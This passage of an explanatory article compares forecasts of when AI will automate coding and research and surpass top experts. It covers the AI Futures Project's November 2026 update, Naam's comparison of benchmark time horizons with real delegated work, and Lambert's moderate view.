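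| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

The definitions of the Automated Coder and SAR compare AI alone with people alone. A team of people and AI might do better than either, so a company could pass both milestones and still employ researchers. Continued hiring therefore wouldn't show that SAR hasn't been reached.

Researchers also disagree about the order in which AI will reach different milestones. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert collected dates that three others gave on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The table follows a summary by GPT-6 Astra in that piece, with times counted from the interview.

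| | Does a month of ordinary office work | Makes AI researchers ten times as productive | Beats top experts at all computer-based work |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | About 1 year, unevenly | About 2 years | 3–4 years |
| Beren Millidge | About 3 years | Finds Schulman's date plausible | About 5 years in areas that laboratories focus on |
| Charlie O'Neill | 1–2 years | 5–10 years | 5–10 years |

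O'Neill expects AI to do ordinary office work years before it makes researchers ten times as productive, because people will still have to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next. Cotra inferred from METR's assessment that AI has already made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. They would measure productivity differently, which explains some of the disagreement, but a gap of five to ten years is too large for that to explain all of it.

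### How the AI Futures Project's model produces dates

The project's model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced in December 2025, predicts both when AI will automate coding and how long the later steps will take. It works roughly like this:

1. It tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
2. It sets the amount of effective compute that an Automated Coder would need.
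3. As AI takes over more coding, research speeds up, so effective compute grows faster.
4. Each doubling of effective compute also improves AI's research taste by some amount. SAR arrives when AI can both carry out experiments and choose them better than the best people, and further gains in ability lead to TED-AI and beyond.

The second step originally relied on METR's time horizons. Suppose the longest horizon is 27 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. An Automated Coder would then arrive in September 2027 if it needs a horizon of one working month (167 hours), in October 2028 if it needs one working year, and in the autumn of 2029 if it needs ten working years. Nobody knows which horizon is required, and in August Lifland and colleagues called this a huge weakness of the method and wrote that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons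 will grow faster than exponentially, which can change the date substantially.

Their preferred replacement is uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work with AI. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the method tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it keeps doubling. For example, if uplift is 1.5 now and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 5, the excess has to grow from 0.5 to 4. That takes three doublings, or 18 months if each takes six. Starting from 1.25 would add only one doubling. But nobody measures uplift well, and the figures come largely from engineers' estimates of their own productivity.

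Once coding is automated, the speed of progress depends mostly on how quickly AI acquires research taste, which is also the hardest factor to measure. With Eli Lifland's settings in the December version of the model, the median simulation took five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland personally expected two years, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, expected one and a half. The project's published forecasts are therefore judgments informed by the model, and they can differ considerably from its output.

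Those judgments have also shifted, first later and then earlier. The December model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### The update of November 2026

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now all think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

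METR's report was the biggest reason. It implies, by Lifland and colleagues' calculation, that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast as it did historically, which matches the result of adding 80% of METR's extra 0.9 to the historical pace of 1. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
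| Extend self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

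The straight-line result is the most striking because it has SAR arriving within a year without AI speeding up research any further, provided the recent pace continues and the project's estimate of the taste required is right. The agreement among the methods is less impressive because nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself. If those figures are too high, most of the dates are too early.

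The full model also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. It keeps only the simulations in which AI is speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, although METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were only 1.3. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave the 1.7 figure less than a 4% chance. Suppose someone trusted that August model and thought METR's finding was five times as likely if the true figure was at least 1.7 than if it was lower. They should now give the higher figure a probability of about 17%. To reach 50%, the finding would have to be 24 times as likely.

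Lifland and colleagues think the August model was wrong and list possible reasons, but haven't settled on one. Their dates also get later when they require the simulations to match a second estimate, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. The rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than in most of the simulations that match only the November figure.

On this measure, reality is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The project also estimated in February that AI was adding only 17% as much to researchers' productivity as the scenario had predicted. Either AI's contribution grew extremely quickly during 2026 or at least one of these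 estimates is very wrong.

The update also implies a short gap between automating research and automating nearly everything. If SAR has, say, a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI has a 50% chance, TED-AI must follow by the end of the year in most cases where SAR arrives.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. But Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, and points out that many changed their forecasts because of the same METR report. The number of revised forecasts is therefore a poor measure of how much new evidence there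 is.

OpenAI plans to have an AI that delivers larger projects on its own by March 2028. That is later than the project's 2027 forecast, even though such an AI could still fall well short of replacing the world's best researchers. OpenAI's target is weak evidence against the faster forecast, because a company can choose a target it is confident of meeting, but it shows that the forecast isn't simply industry marketing.

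### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam has the most direct evidence that forecasters are overestimating current agents. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark for comparable models were 33 times as long as the time horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds a larger gap for the original *AI 2027* scenario, whose time horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's horizon on real work also grew much more slowly than either the scenario or the benchmark trend predicts.

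The slow growth on real work matters more than the size of the gap. If progress on real work stayed 33 times behind the benchmark, with both doubling every 3.6 months, it would lag by about 18 months. If it improves more slowly than the benchmark, the lag keeps growing, and automated research could be many years away.

The tasks researchers delegate to agents may be a biased sample of their work. Researchers may hand over tedious or badly specified jobs and keep those they can do quickly themselves. They also delegate harder jobs as agents improve, but hold back tasks they expect an agent to fail.

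Critics have also pointed out that some tasks may be impossible, such as analysing a file that no longer exists. Even a few of these can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The next table shows the effect on an agent that starts with a 27-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, using the simple curve for METR's horizons with s = 1, when some tasks of every length are made impossible.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
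|---|---|---|
| None | 6.75 hours | 27 hours |
| 15% | 1.7 hours | 19 hours |
| 19% | 20 minutes | 17 hours |

Near this limit, raising the share of impossible tasks from 18% to 19% halves the 80% horizon, which would cancel out a doubling in the agent's ability. So the horizons Naam uses could be very short and barely grow, even if agents were improving quickly.

But impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agent in the last row of the table would finish 73% of three-hour tasks, and nearly half of OpenAI's tasks would have to be impossible for its rate to fall to 46%. If few of them are impossible, the same curve gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Real work therefore seems much harder for agents than benchmarks.

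The 50% horizon has also grown faster than Naam's comparison suggests. Agents finished 23% of these tasks in March, which corresponds to a horizon of about 54 minutes. By the autumn the horizon had reached two and a half hours, doubling roughly every five months. On these rough figures, the horizon on real work is about a year behind the benchmark and slowly falling further behind.

Naam's argument also weakens some forecasts more than others. It is a strong objection to predicting the Automated Coder from time horizons, but the AI Futures Project had already stopped relying on them. The November update depends instead on how fast models at Anthropic are improving, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on the tasks its staff delegate. But METR measured that improvement mostly with benchmarks, so agents could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks without a matching speedup in their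 research ability.

### Lambert's moderate view

Lambert accepts that thousands of agents are doing useful work inside the leading companies, but expects "lossy self-improvement" rather than an explosion, for three reasons. The research that agents can automate is too narrow to offset the exponentially rising cost of better models. Adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns. Building strong models also depends on resources and internal politics, which AI does much less to speed up.

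On this view, AI mainly helps companies keep up their current pace as progress gets more expensive. Lambert expects that designing and testing experiments will soon be ten times as fast, but that forming hypotheses will not, because people have to understand the results and agree on what they mean. Lambert also doubts that companies can keep spending the same share of their computing power on research once they must answer to shareholders.

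The measurements of teams support the point about parallel agents. Lambert's claim that AI only sustains the current pace looks weaker than it did when it was published in September, before METR's assessment. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast, mostly because of AI, AI is already more than offsetting rising costs. Lambert could still be right if the faster pace came from a single jump, or if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.

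Lambert also thinks that the culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies alarm, and that employees surrounded by productive agents will expect dramatic change. These influences are a reason to discount reports about how the work feels, but not measurements of the models. Lambert is quite uncertain and says that a fundamental, imaginative breakthrough by AI would be a reason to reconsider.

Richard Ngo, a researcher quoted by Lambert, expects people who predict an imminent explosion to be "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". By default, he expects no superintelligence within eight years, but he expects change so rapid that those people will seem to have been right. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) similarly separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. Evidence that AI is automating research supports the direction, but a forecast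 of superintelligence in 2027 also depends on the feedback being strong and fast.

Sceptics have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. Skilled geopolitical forecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they overestimated progress only slightly. As recently as August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) said that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade".

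This is a good reason not to dismiss early dates, but it doesn't show that the earliest are right. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in most of its measurable predictions. A forecaster who correctly predicts the next benchmark score can still be wrong about research taste, which no benchmark measures well.

### What to look for in 2027

Some of these disputes are about terminology. If agents run ten times as many experiments but people still choose which ones to run, OpenAI might say that it has an automated researcher, Lambert could call this lossy self-improvement, and the AI Futures Project would say that SAR hasn't arrived, even if all three agree about what the agents can do.

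Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but its wording was too imprecise to assign the prediction a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* therefore used a more precise definition and estimated about a 6% chance that the prediction would come true. It adds that Anthropic should ideally have predicted some intermediate steps, so that people could check its reasoning before the deadline.

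Other disagreements are about facts, and new evidence could settle at least some of them:

| What to watch | Would support the faster forecasts | Would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | New models keep improving at the faster pace, or speed up further | Growth returns to its old rate, so that 2026 looks like a single jump |
| Delegated work at AI companies | Agents finish most week-long tasks with little help | Benchmark scores rise but success on long tasks levels off |
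| Choice of experiments | Agents' choices beat those of experienced researchers when both get the same GPUs | Agents run nearly all the experiments, but results get worse when people stop choosing them |
| Returns to larger teams | Better coordination lets bigger swarms keep finding improvements | Extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or wait for GPUs |

Half of the simulations that match METR's November estimate have SAR by February 2027. If SAR hasn't arrived by spring 2027, that would count against the most aggressive version of the model but not against the simpler extrapolations, which put it in the second half of the year or later. If there is still no sign of it at the end of 2027, the project's forecast will have failed, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow down because they don't think companies are on track to make such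 a system safe.

SAR could also arrive without anyone outside the company noticing, since companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. A company could test for it by giving the same research problem and the same GPUs to a team of agents and to some of its best researchers working without AI. Judges who didn't know which team produced which result could test both sets of improvements on a large model. The human researchers would need months, so a company that wanted an answer in 2027 would have to start early that year.
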